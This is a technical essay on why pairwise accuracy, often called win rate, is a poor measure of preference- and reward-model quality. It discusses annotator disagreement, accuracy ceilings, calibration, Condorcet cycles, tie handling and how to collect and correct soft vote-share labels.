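# Why win rate misleads as a measure of preference-model quality

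## Preference models, their labels and two meanings of win rate

A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which response people will prefer. AI developers build such models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and asking people about every answer would cost too much. They collect a limited number of human choices, train a model to predict them, and then use its predictions instead of asking people again. A common kind is the reward model, typically a language model with an altered final layer, which scores each response separately with a single number, the reward. The response with the higher reward is the predicted favourite.

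Developers usually grade a preference model by how often, given two responses, it picks the one that people picked. Some papers call this the win rate. It doesn't measure how confident the model was or how many people disagreed with the majority, and both matter a good deal for some uses of a preference model.

### Making a preference dataset

Each example in a preference dataset starts with a prompt, often a question from a real user. One or two language models write two responses, and an annotator, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user of a chat product, says which is better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a set of trios, each containing a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one.

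Annotators often record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic researchers in 2022 used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties, but they reduced the answers to a binary signal before training their reward model. Lambert also warns that "chosen" means only that a response beat the one alternative on the screen, and both responses may be wrong.

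The number of annotators per pair varies a lot. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, each comparison gets one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. MultiPref, a research dataset of about 10,000 pairs, has four annotators for each pair. HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs, has three to five, who score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The difference between the two responses' scores serves as the preference. Some preference data requires neither annotators nor judgments of taste. In mathematics, for example, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the correct one "chosen".

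### Ten votes, one label

Suppose ten annotators compare responses A and B, and six prefer A while four prefer B. The vote share of A is the fraction of annotators who prefer it, here 0.6. Statisticians write this observed share as p-hat to distinguish it from p, the share of the whole population the annotators came from that would prefer A. The majority label records only the more popular response, here "A preferred".

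Six people chose A and four chose B, but a file that stores only the majority label records this pair the same way as one on which all ten chose A. The file doesn't show who chose B or how much better the other six thought A was. It also labels B "rejected", the same label it gives to responses that contain bugs or false statements.

Storing labels this way removes some annotator mistakes through majority vote, and it would lose little if disagreement were mostly carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Diverging Preferences*, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Only aggregated labels had been released for these datasets, so they obtained the individual annotations with help from the datasets' creators. They counted the pairs where annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out those where every annotator chose a tie or had only a slight preference.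 These disagreements made up 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Annotators disagreed mostly because their tastes differed. One MultiPref prompt was a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and some people like long answers. When the researchers sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause, verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed, contributed in 14% and 24% (a pair could have several causes). Majority voting therefore removes some mistakes, but most of the disagreement it discards in these two datasets is real difference of opinion.

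### What developers use the model for

The best-known use of a preference model is training another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Developers also use preference models to choose among existing responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The same method can produce training data. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues generated 128,000 responses to 8,000 prompts and used each of nine reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt. They then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on each set of selections and had people vote on the resulting models.

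Finally, a preference model can replace human raters as the judge in a comparison of two chatbots. Researchers often use a general-purpose language model for this, instructing it to compare two answers. This method is known as LLM-as-a-judge, and a language model used this way is also a preference model by the definition above.

### From rewards to probabilities

A reward is an arbitrary number until some rule connects it to people's choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

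P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Their difference, r_A − r_B, is the margin. The exponential of the margin gives the odds that a person prefers A, and the formula turns those odds into a probability:

| Margin | Odds for A | Probability that a person prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.405 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4.6 | about 99 to 1 | 99% |

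If the ten voters were typical, the correct margin for the pair that split them six to four is therefore 0.405. A margin of 4.6 means the model predicts that one person in a hundred would choose B.

Only the difference between rewards counts. Rewards of 2.405 and 2 give the same 60% as rewards of 100.405 and 100, so a reward of 100 is not in itself high. Because margins add up, the preference rates for two pairs can also determine the rate for a third. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), if 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the formula requires that about 78% prefer A to C. Real people's preferences may not follow this rule.

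### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of labeled test pairs on which the preference model gives the chosen response the higher reward. Lambert and colleagues count each such pair as a "win". *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, defines pairwise accuracy the same way and notes that it is "commonly known as win rate" in work on RLHF. A footnote adds that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a win is equivalent to a predicted probability above 50% for the chosen response.

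So the measure depends only on the sign of the margin, not its size. For example, suppose one preference model has margins of 0.405, 0.405, 0.405 and −0.405 in favour of the chosen response on four test pairs, and a second has margins of 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 and −4.6 on the same pairs. Both score 75%, but on the pair they both get wrong, the first model gives the chosen response a 40% chance and the second gives it 1%.

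Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten also changes its predicted probabilities without changing its accuracy. Every pair keeps its order, but every prediction of 60% becomes one of about 98%. A model that predicts the majority's choice with near-certainty on every pair can even get a perfect accuracy score. Accuracy still gives some indication of how good the probabilities are. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy tend to have better calibration (agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies), though the match is imperfect.

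### The other win rate

"Win rate" has an older and more intuitive use, for testing models that write responses. In Zhang and Ranganath's definition, the model and a fixed opponent each respond to the same prompt. The model's head-to-head win rate against that opponent is the probability that people prefer the model's response, averaged over many draws of prompts and responses. MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings* page displays win rates in a typical way, as a grid in which each cell holds the row model's win rate against the column model, excluding ties.

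Two one-line examples, with the same number on purpose:

- **Pairwise accuracy:** on 1,000 labelled pairs, a preference model gives the higher reward to the chosen response 720 times, so its accuracy is 72%.
- **Head-to-head win rate:** chatbots X and Y answer the same 1,000 prompts and people prefer X's answer 720 times, so X's win rate against Y is 72%.

A score of 50% is chance level for pairwise accuracy, but as a head-to-head win rate it means that X is as good as Y, which is a strong result if Y is the best chatbot available. Confusing the two measures can do real harm when someone applies an argument about one to the other. Zhang and Ranganath say in their paper's subtitle that everything in preference learning "should be understood through win rate", by which they mean the head-to-head kind. They explicitly reject ranking accuracy on stored pairs as a way to evaluate a response-writing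 model, because the model might rarely write the responses in those pairs.

Both quantities apply when a preference model judges a head-to-head contest, and even then a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. Frick and colleagues had reward models judge pairs of answers from 20 chatbots and compared the resulting rankings with the one from human votes. On hard prompts, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B agreed with 62.0% of the individual votes, but the rank correlation between its ranking and the human one was only 0.65. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with just 56.6% of the votes but reached a rank correlation of 0.95. Mistakes on single pairs can cancel out over thousands of comparisons, unless they consistently favour some chatbots' answers.

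### What the main benchmarks record as the label

Comparisons of preference models often use three benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor built from mostly new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on votes and another based on correctness.

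| Benchmark | Test item | Source of the label | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response | Pairs with a checkable difference, verified by people | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, most with one chosen and three rejected responses | Depends on the subject: programs, language-model judges, rubrics, manual checks | 25% |
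| PPE, human preference | 16,038 pairs from Arena | One user's vote | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each; accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong | Automatic check of the answer | 50% |

None of them records a vote share. The two RewardBenches omit it deliberately. Lambert and colleagues observed that older test sets made of human choices had accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70% because annotators disagreed. They wanted pairs with a definite answer, such as working code against code with a bug, on which a good reward model should be right every time. Malik and colleagues also preferred tests of correctness to human preferences, which they considered subjective, and in the safety section they took steps to stay conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. This is a sensible way to test whether a preference model can spot a mistake, but we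 can learn very little from a high score about pairs on which reasonable people differ.

The size of the margin does count in one small section of RewardBench 2, called "Ties". It has 102 prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, that have several equally good answers. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. This tests whether a model scores correct answers about equally, not whether it captures disagreement among people. Later users often leave the section out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it because it does not fit the paper's pick-the-best format, and *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the mathematics and safety sections.

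PPE's human-preference part comes closest to recording what people like. Its votes came from 6,120 people, but each pair got only one vote, so the observed share preferring a response can only be 0 or 1, and the accuracy calculation leaves out ties. If 40% of users would prefer B on some pair, the benchmark's label has a 40% chance of being B, in which case a model that correctly picks the majority's choice is marked wrong. This is one reason scores look poor. The best entry on hard prompts, an ensemble of language-model judges, reached 68.6%. PPE also publishes a Brier score, which normally measures how good probabilities are, but computes it against the ranking of the 20 chatbots, not against votes on individual pairs.

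All three benchmarks were still in use in the autumn of 2026. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), from September, reports results on RewardBench 2, PPE, and two further tests that put most weight on correctness, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. *RM-OPD*, from October, still includes the original RewardBench, though RewardBench 2 is now more informative. The top RewardBench 2 score has risen only slightly, from 84.1 in the 2025 paper to 85.0 in *Skill-RM* (2026) a year later. The test format matters when comparing such scores, because *RM-OPD* splits each four-way item into three pairwise comparisons, which can change what a given percentage means.

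Newer benchmarks mostly extend the same approach to other areas. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists versions for instruction following, images, document retrieval and software agents, and adds one for law. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that the established benchmarks mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training and do not show whether a reward model captures what different users want.

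## Why a model that always picks the majority gets a perfect score

In a hypothetical test set of four pairs, we know that exactly 95%, 80%, 60% and 55% of people, respectively, prefer the more popular response. Three preference models each predict the share for each pair.

| Pair | Share preferring the more popular response | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
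| 2 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Model A behaves like the always-majority model, a hypothetical model that gives the majority's choice a probability at or near 1 on every pair. On pair 4, Model A predicts that one person in a hundred will disagree with the majority, when 45 will. Model B predicts the exact split on every pair. Model C always favours the majority's choice, but gives it the same probability whether people are nearly unanimous or almost evenly divided. All three have the same pairwise accuracy, and no model can score higher.

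### Majority labels

A model scores a win whenever it gives the labelled response a probability above 50%. When the test labels are the majority's choices, the always-majority model gives every labelled response a probability near 1, so it wins on every pair and scores 100%. The calculation does not use the vote shares. Models B and C also score 100%, because 0.55 and 0.51 are above 50%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Model A's margin is 4.6 on all four pairs and Model C's is 0.04, while Model B's falls from 2.9 on pair 1 to 0.2 on pair 4. All twelve margins favour the majority's choice. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, so all three models would still score 100% if the margins were larger or smaller.

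Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report a real example in *Judging with Confidence*. They had Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, judge 1,000 pairs of answers. Each pair also had ten votes from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind the judge's probabilities by a constant. This reduced the mean squared distance between the judge's probabilities and the vote shares from 0.116 to 0.084, but its agreement with the majority stayed at 80.74%.

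Accuracy can even rise while the probabilities get worse. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that reward models trained on labels that only marked which response was preferred tended to do worse on two measures of probability quality, despite moderate gains in accuracy.

### Individual votes

Some test sets, such as the human-preference part of PPE, have only one person's vote per pair. No model can keep scoring 100% on such a test for long, but one that always picks the majority still has the highest expected score.

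Suppose a fraction p of people prefer the first response in a pair, and the label is the vote of one person drawn at random. A model that favours the first response matches the label with probability p. A model that favours the second matches it with probability 1 − p. Whatever its confidence, the model has to favour one or the other, so its chance of a win is at most the larger of the two. Averaging over pairs gives the highest accuracy that any model can expect:

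accuracy ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

The always-majority model picks the larger side on every pair, so it reaches this ceiling. In the example, the ceiling is (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.55) / 4, or 72.5%. Model B, which predicts every vote share correctly, also gets 72.5%, as does Model C. A model could do better only by luck or with information about who is voting.

Statisticians call the remainder, the average of min(p, 1 − p), the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) introduced a way to estimate it from vote shares without training a classifier. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama point out in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) that a score approaching or exceeding this limit can mean the model trained on the test data.

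The votes must reflect the same conditions as the test labels. Ushio and colleagues give the example of CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures with about 50 human labels each. The minimum error estimated from those labels was higher than the actual error of a good image classifier, which should be impossible. The volunteers had labelled shrunken pictures, while the official labels were based on the full-size ones. A ceiling computed from one group of annotators may be just as wrong for a test set that another group labelled.

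Most majority labels come from a small panel, so they fall between a single vote and a full count. On pair 4, a majority of five randomly chosen voters will prefer the less popular response about 41% of the time. A model that picks the population's favourite on all four pairs therefore scores 77.8% on average against the majorities of three-person panels and 80.4% against those of five-person panels. Its average score approaches 100% only as the panels grow. Models A, B and C still get identical scores at every panel size.

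### The ceiling in real datasets

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of annotators who sided with the majority in four preference datasets. If the observed vote shares equalled the true ones, this average would be the accuracy ceiling. The last column below adds the average expected if every vote were a coin flip.

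| Dataset | Voters | Average votes per pair | Mean majority share | Same figure for coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4 | 63% | 69% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 69–75% |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | 62% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 7.6 | 84% | about 65% |

The coin-flip figures are well above 50% because a few random votes rarely split evenly. Three voters, for example, always produce at least a two-thirds majority. A dataset with few votes per pair therefore appears to have more agreement, and a higher ceiling, than it does. Ushio and colleagues proved that the minimum error estimated this way is, on average, no higher than the true one, though a single estimate can be too high. As votes are added, the bias shrinks quickly on pairs where most people agree and slowly on pairs near an even split. With five votes on each of the four example pairs,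 the expected average majority share is 79%, while the true ceiling is 72.5%.

This makes some of the four figures much better evidence than others. MultiPref's 63% is lower than random voting would give, so it can hardly be a clean average of majority shares. Ties were probably kept in the total, so that two votes for one response, one for the other and one tie would register as 50%. HelpSteer2's 74% is no higher than three annotators would produce by flipping coins, so we can learn little from it about the real ceiling. PersonalLLM's figure is clearly above chance, but its ten voters are reward models. The most reliable human figure is therefore the one from Reddit TL;DR, which compares summaries of Reddit posts. If its ceiling really is near 84%, a model that matched 84% of individual votes there could improve very little.

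*TASTE* (2026), a newer dataset by Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, reports the full split of votes. Ten professional designers, in two groups of five, ranked images from four image generators on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. All five designers in a group agreed on 17% of the pairs, 36% split four to one, and 47% split three to two. On average, 74.1% of the designers in a group sided with the majority. Coin flips would give 68.75% (the paper's figure of 62.5% is too low), so the designers agreed only a little more than chance would predict.

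Zhu and colleagues add a second, more practical ceiling on accuracy in predicting the panel's majority. They assume that a good model gets every unanimous and four-to-one pair right and does no better than chance on the three-to-two pairs, which gives 76.7%. They would suspect a leak or a labelling mistake if a model scored above 78% on this data. A score of 75% would be close to the best anyone can do here, though a reader used to benchmark scores in the nineties might think it mediocre.

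### The error that remains

Accuracy doesn't account for the size of a prediction, so we need another measure to show what is wrong with Model A. A simple one is the squared difference between the prediction and the vote share.

Take the extreme case of a model that answers only 0 or 1. This is also what is left of a reward model when someone uses it just to pick the better of two responses. If the model answers 1 on a pair with vote share p, the squared distance is (1 − p)². If it answers 0, the distance is p². Picking the majority's choice gives the smaller of the two, so over a whole test set the mean squared distance can't fall below a floor:

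error floor = average of min(p, 1 − p)²

An always-majority model that answers exactly 1 every time has errors of 0.0025, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.2025 on the four example pairs, for an average of 0.101. Half of the total comes from pair 4. The model's accuracy is already perfect, so picking favourites better cannot reduce its error. Model B has an error of zero. Model C gives the same answer for every pair, but its error of 0.072 still puts it closer to the vote shares than any all-or-nothing model can be.

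The floor is zero only if people are unanimous on every pair. Halpern and colleagues use this floor as the baseline for combinations of several reward models, which can get below it. They don't use accuracy as their measure, calling it "ill-suited" to their aim of matching the proportion of annotators on each side.

The always-majority model's poor score under squared distance is an instance of a more general result by Li and colleagues about strictly proper scoring rules, which are scores whose expected value is best only when the model reports the true probability. Whenever people disagree on some pairs, a judge that returns only a verdict does worse under every such rule than a judge that reports the true vote share. This also applies to a single human annotator, who returns only a verdict.

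### When majorities form a cycle

The perfect score has one exception, which concerns reward models. Suppose a third of people rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the last third rank them Z, X, Y. Then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, known since the 1780s.

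A reward model gives each response one number, so it cannot rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. It can therefore match at most two of the three majorities. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for X, Y and Z match the first two but not the third, for an accuracy of 66.7% against majority labels. Against individual votes, the expected score is 55.6%, below the ceiling of 66.7%.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving exact ties aside, a set of rewards can give the majority's choice the higher reward in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The result depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another one wouldn't help. A preference model that reads both responses together and outputs a probability for that pair doesn't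 have this limit, so it can always pick the majority's choice, even when there is a cycle.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested this on four artificial datasets made entirely of cycles. Ordinary reward models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%, under the two-thirds limit, while a model that represents each response by several numbers scored 100% on all four. The test pairs came from the training data in different combinations, so the result mainly confirms what each kind of model can represent.

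It is harder to say how often real majorities form cycles. When Liu and colleagues simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% produced a majority cycle. They also proved that, with three or more labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. I would not put much weight on the second result as a description of the public.

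In the proof, each labeller draws a ranking from a model that gives every response a fixed weight. Under that model, the whole population's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule, which allows no cycles, so the cycles come from asking only a few people about a great many responses.

In TASTE, between 6% and 15% of prompts had a cycle among their four images, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random votes. Each pair received only five votes, so some of these cycles probably arose by chance. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives less weight to cycles in which one of the majorities is close to 50/50, because these are inherently ambiguous.

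Cycles also can't explain a reward model's mistakes on RewardBench or RewardBench 2, because the labels for each prompt only put right answers above wrong ones. Models that can represent cycles do score somewhat higher there, but not because the test labels contain cycles. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a cyclic term to an ordinary reward and reported a gain of 1.23% on RewardBench 2 with a small Gemma model.

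### What accuracy does measure

Accuracy measures whether a model favours the majority's choice in each pair. A model whose predictions equal the true vote shares always does, so it reaches the ceiling. Accuracy well below the ceiling therefore proves that the model's probabilities are wrong, but a model can also reach the ceiling with wrong probabilities.

Agreement with the majority is enough to rule out some models. Zhu and colleagues tested nine ready-made systems on TASTE, six general models that can read images and three built to score pictures. The systems agreed with the designers' majority between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, where guessing gets 50%. We can tell from these scores that they are poor models of designers' taste without examining their probabilities. A small model trained on TASTE itself reached 61.1%.

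Accuracy is more informative about direction when it is scored against individual votes rather than majority labels, because picking the wrong favourite then lowers the score in proportion to how lopsided the pair is. If a model reversed its choice on pair 1 of the example, its expected accuracy would fall from 72.5% to 50%. Reversing pair 4 instead would lower it only to 70%. Scored against majority labels, the model would get 75% after either mistake.

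Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two pairs, alongside the ceiling. A high score on unanimous pairs is good evidence about a model, because when nearly everyone agrees, a probability near 1 is nearly correct. An answer of 1 differs from the vote share by 0.05 on pair 1 and by 0.45 on pair 4.

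## Collecting labels that record disagreement

To check a model's probabilities against people's votes, an evaluator needs a record of every vote from several people who judged the same pair independently. The share of votes for a response can then serve as a soft label, a target such as 0.6 instead of "A preferred".

The order of the two responses should vary from voter to voter. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or people may favour the response they read last. If every voter sees the same order, a bias toward the last response looks like agreement about quality.

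### Datasets with repeated votes

Most of the split votes used in research on preference models come from four public datasets, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses all four.

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | Two crowdworkers and two experts, from a pool of 227 people |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000; 9,125 in the filtered preference edition | 3–5 | Annotators from one vendor |
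| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 after filtering | 3–5 | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, many of them specialists |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | Reward models |

*PersonalLLM* (2024) is by far the largest of these datasets, but its votes come from reward models rather than people. It simulates each "user" as a weighted mixture of ten reward models' scores, while Halpern and colleagues count each model as one voter. The resulting splits show how much the models disagree, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

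Among the human datasets, MultiPref is the best for studying disagreement, because processing removes much of the disagreement from the two HelpSteer preference datasets. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The developers kept only the three most similar scores for each pair and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. They also excluded pairs from training if the average score rounded to zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

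Suppose five people give a pair the scores −2, −2, 1, 1 and 1. The filter keeps only the three 1s, so a three-to-two split appears unanimous.

HelpSteer3 was filtered the same way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a wide spread suggests a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. Such filtering is reasonable for a developer who wants clean training labels, but it removes the subjective pairs, which someone evaluating probabilities needs most. *HPSv3* (2025), which covers images, filters more strictly. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in its main dataset, but only pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95% went into training. Its annotators also had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs, which screens out people with unusual taste as well as careless ones.

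Anyone who uses such a dataset should therefore look for the individual votes recorded before filtering. HelpSteer2's developers have since released theirs, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that other developers should do the same.

### Whom to ask

A vote share describes the population the voters came from, and another population may give a different share. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Hiring only experts wouldn't produce a single authoritative answer, since the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time across the whole dataset.

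Differences like these are easy to miss in aggregate results, but they can affect a preference model because it learns from individual pairs. Jha got the same ranking of the six chatbots in MultiPref from the experts' votes as from the crowdworkers' votes.

Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend defining the target population, recruiting by quota, and recording annotators' backgrounds so that analysts can reweight the votes later. If a chatbot is for the general public, a panel of programmers will give a precise estimate of the wrong population's preferences.

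The instructions given to annotators also affect what their votes record. HelpSteer3 told code annotators to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) told its 3,603 annotators, who lived in five countries, to give their own opinions instead of following a rubric. A rubric makes votes more uniform, but the votes then record how people apply the rubric. Asking for annotators' own opinions is better for a model meant to predict what people like.

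### Ties

About 26% of MultiPref's votes are ties, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). There are several ways to turn them into a vote share, and the choice can change the result considerably. Suppose two people prefer A, one prefers B, and one has no preference:

| Treatment of the tie | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 67% |
| Give half a vote to each response | 62.5% |
| Count it in the total but for neither response | 50% |

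Jha tried several rules for resolving ties and split pools in MultiPref. Experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule.

HelpSteer2 avoided the problem by not offering a tie, to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look more closely. But annotators who have no preference must then pick a response anyway. If they pick at random, the average share is the same as if each tie counted as half a vote for each response, but with more noise. If they tend to pick the second response, the share is also biased.

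A tie can also reflect the voter more than the pair. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, some annotators never called a tie, while one called ties 25.7% of the time. Annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

The safest practice is to let annotators choose a tie and to store three counts for each pair: votes for A, votes for B, and ties. An analyst can then apply any rule for handling ties. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side suits a prediction about everyone, while leaving ties out suits a prediction about people who have a preference.

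### Annotator identities

Each vote should carry a code for the person who cast it, though a name isn't necessary. Without a code, nobody can tell whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority, which is the starting point for finding groups with different tastes. Jha examined four datasets but could not use two of them, because no two people rated the same item in PRISM and Jha's copy of HelpSteer2 had no annotator identities.

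The codes also show how much evidence a dataset really contains. MultiPref's roughly 42,000 votes come from 227 people, or about 184 each. One person who strongly dislikes long answers can shift the results for dozens of pairs in the same direction. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item are best for comparing models reliably. On the DICES dataset, with average absolute error as the measure, the best number rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items. Adding people therefore helps more than collecting extra votes from the same people.

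### Sampling noise

Four voters can't split 70/30, and a small panel will often be much further from the true share than rounding requires. If n people vote independently, the observed share p-hat varies around the population's share p:

variance of p-hat = p(1 − p) / n

At p = 0.7, the variance is 0.0525 with 4 votes and 0.021 with 10. The typical error is the square root of the variance, which is 23 percentage points with 4 votes and 14 with 10. On an evenly divided pair, the typical error falls to 10 points at 25 votes.

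This noise makes every model look worse than it is. If a model predicts a share of q, its expected squared distance from the observed share is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) / n

The first term is the model's real error, and the second is random sampling error in the votes. A perfect model, which predicts 0.7, has a first term of zero but still has an average squared error of 0.0525 with 4 votes and 0.021 with 10. Halpern and colleagues prove a version of this for combinations of reward models.

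The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, so it adds the same expected amount to every model's score on a given test set, and comparisons between models remain fair. But the score itself is misleading, because a model that was wrong by 23 points on every pair would also score 0.0525 against the true shares.

With at least two votes on every pair, an evaluator can remove the noise by subtracting this amount from each pair's squared error and then averaging:

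p-hat(1 − p-hat) / (n − 1)

The divisor is n − 1 because small samples look more unanimous than the population. On average, p-hat(1 − p-hat) is only (n − 1)/n times as large as p(1 − p), so dividing it by n − 1 gives p(1 − p)/n, the noise term. Here is the calculation for the perfect model and four voters:

| Votes for A | Chance of this result | Squared error | Correction | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
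| 0 | 0.8% | 0.490 | 0 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 0.203 | 0.063 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 26.5% | 0.040 | 0.083 | −0.043 |
| 3 | 41.2% | 0.003 | 0.063 | −0.060 |
| 4 | 24.0% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0525 | 0.0525 | 0 |

The corrected error on a single pair can be negative and means nothing by itself. Only the average over many pairs is useful.

The correction is valid only for independent votes from one population. It can't correct for the dissenting votes that were filtered out of HelpSteer. On MultiPref it subtracts slightly too much wherever experts and crowdworkers differ, because exactly two experts and two crowdworkers label each pair, instead of four people chosen at random. If ties count as half-votes, the evaluator should subtract the sample variance of the votes divided by n, which equals the formula above when there are no ties.

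Majority labels suffer more from small panels. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. A panel's majority will favour B this often:

| Number of voters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority favours B | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% |

If 60% of people prefer A, going from one voter to five costs five times as much and prevents only a fifth of the wrong labels. Soft labels do less harm when the sample is unlucky. If two of three voters choose B, the soft label for A is 0.33, which is 27 points too low, while the majority label is 0, which is 60 points too low.

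### What one vote per pair can show

Many datasets, including the human-preference part of PPE, have only one vote per pair. The correction can't be computed for them because it divides by n − 1, which is zero. But a single vote, recorded as 0 or 1, is still an unbiased sample of the population's preference. If the model predicts q and the true share is p, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q = p. Over thousands of pairs, the model with the better probabilities will therefore tend to get the better score.

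The same is true of other proper scoring rules, such as log loss, and it also holds in training. Li and colleagues prove that a judge rewarded by squared error on single votes maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true vote share.

Single votes can't show how people divide on any particular pair. Suppose 1,000 pairs get one vote each, and 700 of the votes favour the first response. Every pair might split people 70/30, or everybody might agree on every pair, preferring the first response in 700 pairs and the second in 300. A model that predicts a 70% preference for the first response on every pair would be perfect in the first case and useless for telling the pairs apart in the second, but it would get the same score against the votes in both.

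A second vote on each pair distinguishes the two cases. Two voters would agree on 58% of pairs in the first case and on all of them in the second. In general, half the rate at which two random voters disagree estimates the average p(1 − p), which is the noise in a single-vote score. An evaluator can therefore collect second votes on a random subset of a test set and subtract this estimate of the noise from the average score for the whole set.

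### Many pairs or many votes

With money for 10,000 votes, a developer could buy one vote on each of 10,000 pairs or ten votes on each of 1,000. For estimating an average over all pairs, such as one chatbot's head-to-head win rate against another, one vote per pair is best. If T is the total number of votes and n the number per pair, the variance of the average is

(W + nB) / T

W is the average of p(1 − p), and B measures how much the true share varies from pair to pair. A larger n makes the estimated average less accurate because the same number of votes covers fewer pairs. If true shares average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical error of the estimated average is 0.5 percentage points with one vote per pair and 0.8 with ten.

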